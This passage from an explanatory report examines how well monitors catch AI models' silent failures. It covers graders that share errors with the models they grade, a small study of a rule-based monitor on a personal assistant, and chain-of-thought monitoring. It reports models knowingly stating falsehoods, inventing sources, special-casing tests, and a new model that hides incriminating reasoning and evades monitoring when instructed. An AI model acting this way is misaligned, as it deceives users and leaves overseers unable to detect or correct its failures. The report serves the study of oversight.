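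The objection is weakest where the grader only has to compare two records. If a model claims to have run a search and the log contains none, the grader can spot the contradiction without knowing anything the graded model didn't. False statements that both models would make are harder to catch. If both would attribute the same non-existent article to a real nursing researcher, nothing in the reply or its chain of thought would look suspicious, and a grader without web access would probably let it pass. A second grader from another developer might help, as in Transluce's study of coding sessions, but models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, so they could still share some mistakes.

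OpenAI said in March 2026 that the monitor for its internal coding agents had flagged everything employees had reported, and more. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison doesn't show how many failures both they and the monitor missed.

In a small study, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to automate a careful user's reading, with mixed results. Wu added a monitor to a personal assistant whose silent failures people had mostly found by reading its output. Every morning, the monitor applies five fixed rules, each based on a past incident, to the assistant's recent texts. One rule checks for error codes in text meant for the user, which would have caught the invented "crisis" at Hugging Face. If a rule finds something, a language model reads the text and must quote its evidence word for word. The software discards any quotations that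 aren't in the text and drops the accusation if none are left.

On saved examples, the fixed rules caught all six failures of the kinds they were written to catch, as expected, and raised no false alarms on four sound texts. They missed all four failures of other kinds, such as an invented report that a conference had accepted a paper. Four is a very small sample, but a monitor that caught half of such failures would miss all four only about 6% of the time.

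Most of the system's incidents also left no evidence for such a monitor to detect. Wu classified 24 of them and found that 16, such as a program stopping without any message, left no sign in the text that reached the user. Only three were clearly detectable by the monitor.

In live use, the monitor's verdicts counted towards the system's alerts for 12 recorded days in July and August 2026, and it raised none. Wu had fixed the rules of analysis beforehand, so the study reports the precision as undefined instead of claiming that the monitor made no mistakes. Another 56 daily records up to early October also contained no alerts. Like a lack of complaints, a lack of alerts may mean that there was nothing to find or that the monitor was unable to find it. The monitor missed at least one failure. In August, Wu noticed that a nightly summary had invented a label for a source's reliability, and added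 a sixth rule the same day.

The monitor itself had ten silent failures during the study. In one, the language model received only the first 2,000 characters of a complete document and flagged it as cut short. In another, the monitor's reports contained for a day the false statement that its verdicts affected the system's quality scores. People found these faults by examining the monitor's code and output, and its ordinary checks revealed none of them.

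This is only weak evidence that a grader shares the mistakes of the model it grades. The test on saved examples used no language model, and none ran during the 12 days of live use because no rule had found anything for it to read. Claude also helped Wu build and judge the monitor, and drafted the paper. The results better support the narrower point that fixed rules catch repeats of known failures, while a person is still needed to find new ones. Wu kept the weekly half-hour of reading and now uses it mainly to look for unfamiliar failures.

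### Monitors that rely on the chain of thought

A monitor that reads the chain of thought has information that users lack, but only if the model writes it down. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. The advantage may be smaller for some failures. Williams and colleagues replayed public WildChat conversations to forecast dishonest and similar behaviour. When they hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error of the forecasts rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

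OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Monitors also did significantly worse when they had the full context. Six months earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 as only somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5 Thinking.

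OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. An assistant answering a question about ferries has no such instruction, so the effect on ordinary conversations may be much smaller. But even a modest effect would make it harder to compare models. Suppose a model knowingly states something false in 1,000 of every 100,000 replies, and its reasoning reveals this in 30% of them. The monitor flags 300. If the next model does so just as often but its reasoning reveals only 15%, the monitor flags 150, and the failure rate appears to the developer to have halved.

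In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. Astra also kept to its authorised limits more often in other tests, which supports that view, so at least part of the drop in flags probably reflects better behaviour. But a model that is harder to monitor would also receive fewer flags, even if it behaved no better, and OpenAI's safety overview doesn't include an estimate of how much of the drop this explains.

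The company has extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. This should cover much of the coding and business traffic that the study of 1.3 million conversations left out, but the overview gives no failure rates for that traffic.

Future models may put even less of their reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers alarmed several AI safety experts. This design passes text through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

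Some monitoring would still work after such a change. A monitor could tell from the log of tool calls that no search took place, and from the code that the model special-cased a test. OpenAI's count of fabricated facts would be affected much more, because only the chain of thought distinguishes a knowing falsehood from a mistake. Without it, a monitor would have to check each statement against outside sources, as a librarian would check "Halvorsen and Pike".
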